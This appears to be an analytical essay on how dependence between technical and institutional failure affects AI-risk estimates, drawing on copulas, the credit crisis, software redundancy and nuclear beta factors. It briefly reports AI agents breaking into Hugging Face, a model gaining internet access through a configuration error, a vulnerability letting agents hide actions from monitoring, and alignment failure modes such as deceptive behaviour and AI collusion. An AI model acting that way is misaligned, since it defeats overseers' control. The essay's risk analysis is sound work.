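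### Where a copula adds something

With three premises, the marginals leave four numbers free. Three are the joint probabilities of the pairs, and the fourth is the probability that all three premises are true, which the pairs do not determine. Suppose each premise has probability 0.5 and every pair is independent. If the three are fully independent, all of them are true with probability 0.125. But two other distributions have the same marginals and the same pairwise independence. In one, either none or exactly two of the premises are true, with those four combinations equally likely, so the probability of all three is 0. In the other, either exactly one or all three are true, again with four equally likely combinations, so the probability of all three is 0.25.

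A Gaussian copula produces a complete joint probability table from the marginals and pairwise correlations alone. For three premises with probabilities of 0.5, for example, setting every correlation r to 0 always gives a probability of 0.125 that all three hold. This is useful to an analyst who has no other information, but it means that the Gaussian form determines much of the table. Six marginals leave 57 numbers undetermined, and the analyst supplies only 15 of them as correlations, while the copula supplies the other 42. Dependence can have a large effect. For six premises with probabilities of 0.8, raising r from 0 to 0.5 for every pair raises the probability that all of them hold from 0.26 to about 0.48.

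Copulas are also useful for second-order uncertainty. Take two successive conditional probabilities in a chain like Carlsmith's. The assessor thinks that each is either 0.2 or 0.8, with even odds. The product of the two can then take three values:

| How the two probabilities move | Product 0.04 | Product 0.16 | Product 0.64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
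| Together | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.34 |
| In opposite directions | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.16 |

When the probabilities move together, the low-risk and high-risk results each become twice as common, and the middle one disappears. A Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random many thousands of times, produces the first row if it samples each probability separately, as Carlsmith did. If the assessor believes the probabilities move together, sampling them separately makes both extremes look too rare.

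If each probability can take only two values, one number again describes the dependence. Most assessors would spread their uncertainty over a continuous range, in which case Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula. Suppose each probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If the two always move together rather than independently, the average product rises only from 0.25 to 0.28, but the chance of a product above 0.5 rises from about 5 per cent to 15 per cent. Between these two cases, the result depends on the copula family as well as the strength of dependence. GlobalCapital's *Copulas in Finance* compares several families for a portfolio of two assets. At one dependence setting, the 5th percentile of returns ranges from about −23 to −20 depending on the family, and the Clayton copula gives the worst figure.

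### The warning from credit markets

Banks and credit rating agencies used the hidden-threshold model on a large scale before the 2007–08 financial crisis. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace its history through documents and 114 interviews with market participants. Between 1987 and 1991, the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek developed a model of a large pool of corporate loans. In it, the hidden variable is the value of a company's assets, and the company defaults if that value falls too low. Vasicek reasoned that asset values must be correlated because all companies depend on the wider economy. He had almost no data on how strongly they were correlated, so he used the standard model of asset prices and the most familiar way of correlating them, the multivariate normal distribution.

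The table uses his formula for a pool in which each loan has a 2 per cent chance of default. The bottom row is a separate calculation that uses the same 2 per cent chance but assumes nothing about dependence.

| Correlation between asset values | Chance that over 10% of loans default | Chance that over 30% default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | below 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.9% |
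| 0.99 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Unknown dependence | 0 to 20% | 0 to 6.7% |

The expected share of defaults is 2 per cent in every row. At the upper limit in the middle column, defaults always come in clusters of a tenth of the pool, which can occur 20 per cent of the time because 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Near-perfect correlation is less dangerous by this measure, because nearly all of the expected loss then comes from a 2 per cent chance that almost every loan fails. Rüschendorf and colleagues write that a related finding surprised practitioners, namely that perfect positive dependence does not give the worst "value-at-risk", the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small chosen probability. The finding led to a rethink of basic recommendations in risk regulation.

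Partial knowledge of the dependence narrows such ranges unevenly. Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*, consider the sum of 20 standard normal risks. The standard deviation of the sum is 4.47 if the risks are independent, but can be anything from 0 to 20 if their dependence is unknown. They then suppose that the analyst trusts a model with independent risks except when at least one risk lands in the most extreme 0.05 per cent at either end of its distribution. That leaves only about 2 per cent of outcomes in doubt, and the range shrinks to between 4.40 and 5.65. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 per cent puts 18 per cent of outcomes in doubt and widens the range to between 3.89 and 10.6. For value-at-risk at very high confidence levels, they find that the range can stay wide even if the analyst knows the joint distribution almost completely,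 because the answer can depend on the small part that remains unknown.

Vasicek's model covered a single period. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, modelled how long each company survives and joined the survival times with a copula. He borrowed the idea from actuaries, who had used copulas to model the tendency of one spouse to die soon after the other. Banks and rating agencies applied Gaussian models to collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds on which investors buy claims ranked by seniority. The lowest claims absorb the first losses. The most senior claims lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so their value depends heavily on the correlation, as in the right-hand column of the table above.

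The worst losses came from CDOs whose pools consisted of claims on other pools, mostly of subprime mortgages. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, report that rating agency analysts had little data on how such securities move together and relied largely on judgement. In 2001, Standard & Poor's set the correlation between securities from the same sector at 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. On that assumption, a pool of mediocre mortgage securities could support a very large top-rated claim. When house prices fell, the securities failed together. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, and the insurer AIG lost $33 billion.

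Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, put much of the blame on Li's formula. His article in the magazine *Wired* described a model that became deeply entrenched and made people so much money that they largely ignored warnings about its limits. MacKenzie and Spears call the focus on Li "quite wrong". By the time of the crisis, the agencies had only partly moved from the earlier single-period models to Li's type. They consider three other factors far more consequential:

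- Separate groups within each agency rated the mortgage securities and the CDOs built from them.
- The agencies estimated default probabilities from a period of almost continuously rising house prices.
- The agencies treated pools of mortgage securities much like pools of corporate debt, with a correlation at most modestly higher.

Bankers also gamed the ratings. Two interviewees described using optimisation software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still earn a top rating for most of the pool.

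This account draws on people with reasons to deflect blame, as MacKenzie and Spears recognise. But 29 of the interviews took place before the crisis, and modellers were already criticising the Gaussian copula then. Their main complaint was that the prices of different claims on the same pool implied different correlations, always with a higher one for the most senior claims. During the crisis, the price of insuring the safest claims sometimes rose so high that no correlation could reproduce it. Modellers who wanted to change the model still had trouble doing so, because accountants and risk managers judged their valuations against those of other banks, which used the same model.

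The Gaussian form was therefore a poor description of dependence in extreme conditions, but it wasn't the main cause of the disaster. The banks' derivatives departments, which used the most sophisticated versions, lost about a billion dollars each, too little to destroy a global bank. The main errors were in the inputs. The agencies took their default probabilities from good years and their correlation from a different kind of asset, and a more elaborate copula with the same inputs could have failed just as badly. An assessor of AI risk could repeat both errors by estimating G from how governments have handled weaker technologies and borrowing r from whatever field has data.

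### What evidence could fix r

Credit analysts could at least infer a correlation from data on many companies over many years and, from 2003–04, from market prices. If the same pair of events repeats often enough, estimating the dependence is straightforward. Genest and Neslehova show how to do this for two yes-or-no variables by counting how often each combination occurs and choosing the copula parameter that reproduces the counts.

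The estimate of r is imprecise even under good conditions. Suppose that the true joint probability of T and G is 0.40, that we know both marginals exactly, and that we could observe a hundred independent worlds. The range within one standard error would then be about 0.5 to 0.7. With ten worlds, it would be very roughly 0.2 to 0.9. We have only one world, and we will learn its outcome too late to use it in the estimate.

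Substitutes for repeated observations all have problems. One could check whether engineering and regulatory failures tended to coincide in past technologies, but the answer would apply to AI only as far as AI resembles those technologies. The records can also mislead, because a database of accidents omits the cases in which nothing went wrong. In the running example, P(G given T) = 0.8. Removing the cases where neither premise holds raises P(G given not T) to 1, so the dependence would look negative although it is positive.

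One could also check whether AI companies with weaker safety research have weaker internal oversight, but this would compare companies at one moment, whereas T and G are claims about how the whole field and its institutions turn out. A race could weaken safety research and oversight equally at every company, creating strong dependence between T and G without any correlation across companies. A prediction market could supply prices for T, for G and for both together, but those prices would reflect what traders believe about the dependence. Credit markets had such prices, which did not protect investors.

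So r has to come from judgement, but it is a strange thing to judge because it describes two variables that nobody observes, and copulas with very different hidden dependence fit the same facts about T and G. A question about P(G given T) is about the world: if developers had not made these systems safe in time, how likely is it that institutions would fail to stop a dangerous deployment? Psychologists have run experiments on how well people answer both kinds of question. For two premises there is little reason to ask for r, since an answer of 0.8 for P(G given T) already implies r = 0.61 in a Gaussian model.

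When there are many premises or the probabilities are uncertain, a copula can still be useful for testing whether the conclusion changes under several strengths of dependence. Genest and Neslehova recommend copulas without qualification for such robustness studies, but advise caution about interpreting the dependence. An analyst who tries only Gaussian copulas will miss possible dependence in the tails, so the test should include a family such as Clayton.

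The banks' version of the model suggests a better way to look for evidence. To save computing time, their modellers assumed that all the correlation between companies came from one or more shared factors, most often a single one interpreted as the state of the economy. Given the values of those factors, they could treat the defaults as independent. In the same construction for T and G, with r = 0.61 and a single shared factor that influences both hidden variables equally, the factor would account for 61 per cent of the variance of each. If an assessor can say what that factor is, for instance how intensely companies and states are racing, evidence about the factor is also evidence about the dependence.

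## Modelling a shared cause explicitly

An assessor who can name what connects T and G can add it to the model as a separate variable, called a common-cause node. For example, let H be the claim that companies and states are racing intensely to build powerful AI. The assessor then gives five numbers: the probability of H, the probability of T with and without H, and the probability of G with and without H. Bayesian networks contain many such variables, but one is enough to show the method.

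The method also assumes conditional independence, which means that T and G are independent for anyone who knows whether H is true. Learning that developers had failed to make their systems safe must not change the probability that institutions fail, whether or not there is an intense race. For someone who does not know whether H is true, T and G are still dependent, because T is evidence about H.

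### How much a shared cause adds

Write h for P(H), and t₁ and t₀ for the probabilities of T with and without H. The shift in T is t₁ − t₀. Define g₁, g₀ and the shift in G in the same way, and let a and b be the marginals as before. Under conditional independence,

P(T and G) = h × t₁ × g₁ + (1 − h) × t₀ × g₀

The marginal a is the weighted average of t₁ and t₀. So t₁ is above a by (1 − h) times the shift in T, and t₀ is below it by h times the shift. The same goes for G. After substituting these expressions, every term that contains only one of the shifts cancels, which leaves

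P(T and G) = ab + h(1 − h) × (shift in T) × (shift in G)

Suppose P(H) is 0.5, and that a race raises T from 0.3 to 0.7 and G from 0.4 to 0.8.

| | T | G | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| H false | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.34 |

The marginals are the same as in the running example, and the joint probability is 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. The arithmetic is the same as for the assessor whose guesses about T and G rose and fell together. Naming H adds a reason why T and G vary together and something to look for in the world.

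Modelling a race that more than doubles the probability of T and doubles that of G raises the joint probability by only 0.04. The effect is small because T affects the estimate of G only through H, and the link weakens at each step. Learning that T is true raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.7. Multiplying that increase of 0.2 by the 0.4 difference that H makes to the probability of G raises the latter from 0.60 to 0.68.

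| P(H) | T without H, with H | G without H, with H | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.28, 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.20, 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46, 0.86 | 0.56, 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.26 |

In every row, P(T) is 0.5 and P(G) is 0.6. The second row matches the assessor who thinks P(G given T) is 0.8. If a race is the only link between T and G, and is as likely as not, that assessor must accept that a race raises the probability of T from roughly 18 to 82 per cent. Someone who finds this too extreme should lower the 0.8 or look for other links.

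A shared cause, like other forms of dependence, has a larger proportional effect when both premises are improbable. Suppose H has a probability of 0.05 and raises the probability of each premise from 0.06 to 0.86. Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.10, and their joint probability is about 0.04, four times the 0.01 expected under independence.

Several weak causes raise the joint probability less than one might expect. If four independent causes each have a probability of 0.5 and each shift T and G by 0.2, with additive effects, the joint probability rises by 4 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.04. If the four always occur together, they act as a single cause with shifts of 0.8, and the rise is 0.16. Short timelines and fierce competition probably tend to occur together, so their combined effect would fall between the independent case and the case where they always coincide.

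H can matter to a decision even when it barely changes the average. The joint probability is 0.56 with a race and 0.12 without one, so good evidence about H would move the estimate much further than adding H to the model did.

### When H does not explain everything

The figure of 0.34 depends on conditional independence. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds apply separately to each kind of world. The joint probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7 with a race, and between 0 and 0.3 without one. The average is therefore between 0.25 and 0.50. The marginals alone give 0.10 to 0.50, so the five numbers raise only the lower limit.

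A direct effect of T on G would break the assumption that they are independent given H. Suppose that in both kinds of world, an unsolved technical problem directly raises the probability of institutional failure by 0.2, perhaps because unreliable systems are harder to regulate. If the probabilities of T and G in each kind of world stay the same, the joint probability rises from 0.34 to 0.38. The direct effect is half the size of the shifts that H causes, but it adds about as much to the joint probability because it does not pass through a third variable.

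The assumption can also fail because H is too coarse. Races vary in intensity, and a yes-or-no variable groups mild ones with desperate ones. Suppose intensity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that T rises linearly with it from 0.1 to 0.9 and G from 0.2 to 1. Splitting the scale at 0.5 reproduces the worked example, with a joint probability of 0.34. The correct value is slightly higher, 0.353, because T and G still rise together within each half. The error is small here, and an assessor can avoid it by modelling intensity as a continuous variable.

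### The difficulty function

Software engineers developed the continuous version to study N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for the same task and the system adopts the majority answer. Language models have revived interest in the method by making programs easier to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

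Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even teams that never communicate should not expect this. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of all the programmers who might do the job whose program would fail on x. They call it an intensity. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call it the difficulty function. Given a particular input, two teams picked at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

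P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Some inputs are harder than others, so the variance is positive. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 in one set of conditions and 0.6 in another. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if the tosses were independent.

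The effect is much larger when failures are rare and confined to a few inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a program fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, over a hundred times the 0.000034 expected if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs that fail twice in 10,000 uses on average. Getting the probability of a wrong majority below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen under their model. On inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

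For T and G, the analogue of an input is a way that AI development could go. Each possible course of events has a difficulty for safety researchers and another for institutions, so the variance becomes a covariance:

P(T and G) = ab + covariance of the two difficulties

This is the identity for H with any number of states. Littlewood and Miller's extension of the software model, which covers teams that have to use different methods, also has two difficulty functions. In its ideal case, whatever is hard for one method is easy for the other. For teams drawn from the same pool, the dependence term is a variance, which can't be negative, so on average they can't do better than independence. For T and G the term is a covariance, which can be negative, and the mathematics doesn't determine its sign.

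### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their answers with those of a reference program already tested on several million cases.

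The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But they often failed on the same cases:

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, there would have been about 126 such cases. The actual number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain the difference.

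Contact between students is also an unlikely explanation, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also qualifies. But programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and this fault made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

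Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 0.07 per cent of cases, and a majority vote among three failed on 0.004 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues warn that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow real diversity. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

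Knight and Leveson reply that the UCLA team counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. In their own experiment, faults with no obvious connection often caused programs to fail on the same case. They add that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also cite a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which found the same dependence and was run by a group that included John Kelly, one of the critics.

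This account comes from one side of the dispute, and the NASA study was not entirely separate, because Virginia was one of the four universities and Eckhardt led the group. Still, none of the quoted objections explains why inferior student programs would fail on the same cases. Littlewood and colleagues, writing about fifteen years after the experiment, treat the rejection of independence as settled, but Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the one problem they tested.

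We can't infer the sign or size of the dependence between T and G from the experiment, because safety researchers and governments do different jobs. But it does undermine the argument that T and G are independent because AI companies and regulators work separately. The students in Virginia and California also worked separately, and their errors were still correlated.

### Shared failure modes among alignment techniques

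*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI safety. Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several protections so that one can work when another fails. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together. Dung and Mai therefore ask which conditions, which they call failure modes, would defeat several techniques at once.

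They examine seven techniques. Three are cheap and fit the way companies already train models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a human breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve, and the results are used to train a stronger system. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The table lists the techniques they mark as vulnerable to each failure mode and omits those they mark as unclear.

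| Failure mode | Vulnerable techniques |
|---|---|
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow extra training makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
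| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

The three cheap techniques share nearly all their failure modes, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering are largely complementary, and Dung and Mai recommend research into combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the problems in theory, but they are expensive or reduce performance.

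Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes, and omits monitoring and safety evaluations, among others. They also judge iterated amplification inconsistently, marking it as safe from deception and collusion in the table but describing it as possibly prone to both in the text. A reader who follows the text would count five techniques vulnerable to early deception instead of four.

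The marks also don't give probabilities, so counting them can't measure dependence. Suppose two techniques share a failure mode that occurs with probability 0.2 and raises each one's chance of failing from 0.1 to 0.3. By the identity, both fail with probability 0.026, against 0.020 under independence. Another pair could have the same marks in the table, but if their shared failure mode makes failure certain and nothing else causes it, whenever one fails, so does the other.

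The method carries over easily, though, as a way of finding candidates for H. The assessor lists conditions, marks those that would make T more likely and those that would make G more likely, and examines any with both marks. The last row of the table is already such a condition, since whether developers bear the cost of safer techniques depends partly on what competitors do and what governments demand.

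### Candidate shared causes

Four conditions could plausibly make both premises more likely:

| Cause | How it makes T more likely | How it makes G more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | Safety research has less time | Laws and agencies arrive too late |
| Competition | Developers skip costly safety measures | Governments hesitate to restrain their own companies |
| Scarce expertise | Too few people work on safety | Regulators can't judge the systems |
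| Secrecy | Outsiders can't find or reproduce faults | Governments learn of dangers late |

Competition has the strongest case as a shared cause. Carlsmith relies on it for both alignment difficulty and the failures that follow, and Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid the most robust techniques for fear of falling behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In effect, the company made a safeguard depend on the state of the race, which fits the governance side. But one company's policy can't show how far a race shifts G for the whole field, and the change is little evidence about T.

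For short timelines, Dung and Mai argue that sudden jumps in capability could defeat four of their seven techniques, because the people or models supervising would no longer keep up. On the governance side, official processes are slow. An executive order of September 2026 gave the president's science adviser 60 days just to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that only Congress can adopt the definition.

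Most of the evidence on expertise concerns G. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026), a summary of another outlet's analysis, says that the US government will depend on companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. A small pool of experts makes both failures more likely, but scarcity does not always produce positive dependence. Moving people from a regulator to a company's safety team makes technical failure less likely and governance failure more likely.

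The effect of secrecy is also ambiguous. In October 2026 the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review had found several vulnerabilities inside OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The case suggests that outside access uncovers technical problems and that the public hears of them late. But secrecy about how to build dangerous systems can keep them away from reckless actors, which would make G less likely.

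These sources give reasons to expect a shift in a particular direction, but none measures it. Nuclear analysts have far more failures to count, yet instead of trying to list every shared cause, they often estimate the overall fraction of failures due to shared causes, called the beta factor.

### When failure provokes a response

Technical failure could also make institutional failure less likely by causing a visible accident, W, that alarms governments without being catastrophic. W comes after the technical problem and before the response, so it is not a shared cause. But if T affects G only through W, then T and G are independent given W, and the same identity applies.

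Suppose W has a probability of 0.75 if T is true and 0.25 if T is false, and that W lowers the probability of G from 0.8 to 0.4. P(T) and P(G) are still 0.5 and 0.6. P(G given T) is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the joint probability of T and G is 0.25, compared with 0.30 if they were independent.

An assessor may think both mechanisms operate. Suppose a race raises the probability of T by 0.4, as before, and that the probability of G rises by 0.4 with a race and falls by 0.4 after an accident. With the marginals unchanged, the joint probability is 0.29, almost the same as under independence, even though T and G are connected in two ways. That figure would no longer apply for an assessor who learned that there was a race or that no accident had occurred.

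An accident can also produce positive dependence. If it leads developers to put more effort into safety and governments to regulate, it lowers the probability of both failures, so the two shifts have the same sign and their product is positive. The sign depends on whether the accident mainly reveals an unsolved technical problem or also helps to solve it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-August, OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During this pause, the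 company had agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. The incident prompted both restraint and technical work, though better containment is only part of making a system reliably safe.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the incidents played a part. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and IANS notes that the one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirements. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, thinks such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

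Later news is mixed, with the United States and China negotiating over shared dangers while competing for control of the technology. In September they discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. By mid-November it was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That same month the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which included a promise to stop theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

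Short pauses and a voluntary accord suggest a weak response. If an accident lowered the probability of G by 0.1 instead of 0.4, the joint probability in the earlier example would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.29. But the 2026 incidents were far from catastrophic, and a disaster that killed people might provoke much stronger measures. An assessor who expects such a disaster first, with enough time left to respond, has reason to use a larger shift.

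## What nuclear plant records show: the beta-factor model

Reactor designers guard against failure with redundancy, installing two or three pumps, valves or generators where one would do. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. That figure can be far too low if a single cause can disable both pumps, and nuclear engineers have spent about fifty years collecting records of such causes.

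In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam sealing the gap around some electrical cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Those systems had separate pumps, but their cables ran close together. Operators kept the core covered with water from pumps meant for other purposes. A year later Rubel (1976), at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, still saw little evidence that anyone was trying to find such failures, let alone seriously applying formal reliability methods to them.

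Most cases are less dramatic. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes an operator who tests three backup feedwater pumps one after another in a monthly check and leaves the discharge valves closed on all three. If a small reactor coolant leak followed and nobody intervened, the core would melt.

### A shortcut between two bounds

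The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) seven months after the fire. The study estimated the accident risks of commercial plants and included an appendix on what it called common-mode failures. Its analysts had almost no data on how often redundant parts fail together, so they worked from bounds, as Samanta and Mitra explain. For two valves that an operator might leave closed, the lower bound was the probability of both errors if they were independent, and the upper bound was the probability of the less likely error. The analysts assumed that the true value followed a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and used its median, which is the geometric mean of the bounds (the square root of their product).

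In the running example the bounds are 0.30 and 0.50, and their geometric mean is √(0.30 × 0.50) = 0.39, which makes P(G given T) about 0.77. The upper bound is Fréchet's, but the lower bound is the value under independence, because the analysts ruled out negative dependence from the start. With Fréchet's lower bound of 0.10, the same method would give 0.22.

Samanta and Mitra report that Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues called the geometric mean arbitrary in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The problem can be seen with two identical parts. If each fails with probability p, the bounds on the probability that both fail are p² and p, and their geometric mean is p√p. The chance that the second part fails, given that the first has failed, is then √p.

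| Each part fails | Both, if independent | Both, by geometric mean | Second fails, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 1% |

This method treats better parts as less exposed to shared causes, but a more reliable bearing does not protect the second pump from a flood. Samanta and Mitra conclude that the method increasingly underestimates the probability of joint failure as the separate probabilities fall, because it relies on an implausible lower bound.

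The review group was less concerned about the choice of model in general. It thought most models would not give wildly different answers, and that analysts could use any of them if they also estimated and stated the uncertainty from that choice. Samanta and Mitra followed this suggestion by trying several distributions between the same two bounds and counting the spread of the results as part of the uncertainty. Such crude bounds have not disappeared. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, note that studies of earthquake risk have long assumed that components fail either independently or all together.

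### Splitting off the shared part

Karl Fleming proposed a different approach in 1974 at Gulf General Atomics, which was assessing the risks of gas-cooled reactors. He divided each component's failures into those from its own causes and those from causes that also disable its partners. Beta is the fraction of failures that are of the second kind.

If q is the total probability that a component fails, the shared part is βq and the part due to its own causes is (1 − β)q. Two identical components both fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each fails from its own causes. Treating the latter as independent gives

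P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.0001 and the rest contributes 0.00000081. The joint probability is about 0.0001, a hundred times the independent value of 0.000001. A third pump would barely help. If the failures were independent, it would cut the probability of total failure to one in a billion, but the shared cause disables all three pumps, so the probability stays at about one in ten thousand.

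Unlike the geometric mean, beta can be estimated from records. Fleming and Raabe estimated it for six types of component and found values between 0.1 and 0.2.

T and G have different probabilities, so the formula needs a small change. Let c be the probability of a shared cause that makes both premises true, and set c = β × 0.5, so that beta is the fraction of T's probability that the shared cause accounts for. In the remaining worlds, which have probability 1 − c, T is still true with probability 0.5 − c in total and G with 0.6 − c. If T and G are independent within those worlds,

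P(T and G) = c + (0.5 − c)(0.6 − c) / (1 − c)

| Beta | c | P(T and G) | P(G given T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

This is the most extreme form of common-cause node, since the shared cause makes both failures certain instead of just more likely. An assessor who believes P(G given T) is 0.8 would have to attribute two thirds of the probability of technical failure to a cause that also guarantees institutional failure. Fleming's reactor values would move the estimate from 0.30 to 0.31 or 0.32.

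### Decisive for rare failures, small for likely ones

The same beta of 0.1 multiplies the joint probability of two pump failures by a hundred and barely changes the estimate for T and G. Subtracting the independent value ab from the formula leaves a simple expression for what the shared cause adds:

c(1 − a)(1 − b) / (1 − c)

The two brackets are the probabilities that each premise is false. If failures are likely, both brackets are small and the shared cause adds little, because both failures would often have happened without it. For pumps that almost never fail, the brackets are close to 1, so the shared cause adds nearly its full probability to the probability that both fail independently, which is almost zero.

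| Each fails with probability | Both, if independent | Both, with beta of 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.001 |

For rare failures the ratio is roughly beta divided by q, plus a little less than 1. As with the Fréchet bounds, ignoring dependence distorts low estimates most, and even a beta of 0.1 is enough to distort them. Someone whose probabilities are near one half can ignore a beta of 0.1, because ordinary uncertainty about either marginal matters more.

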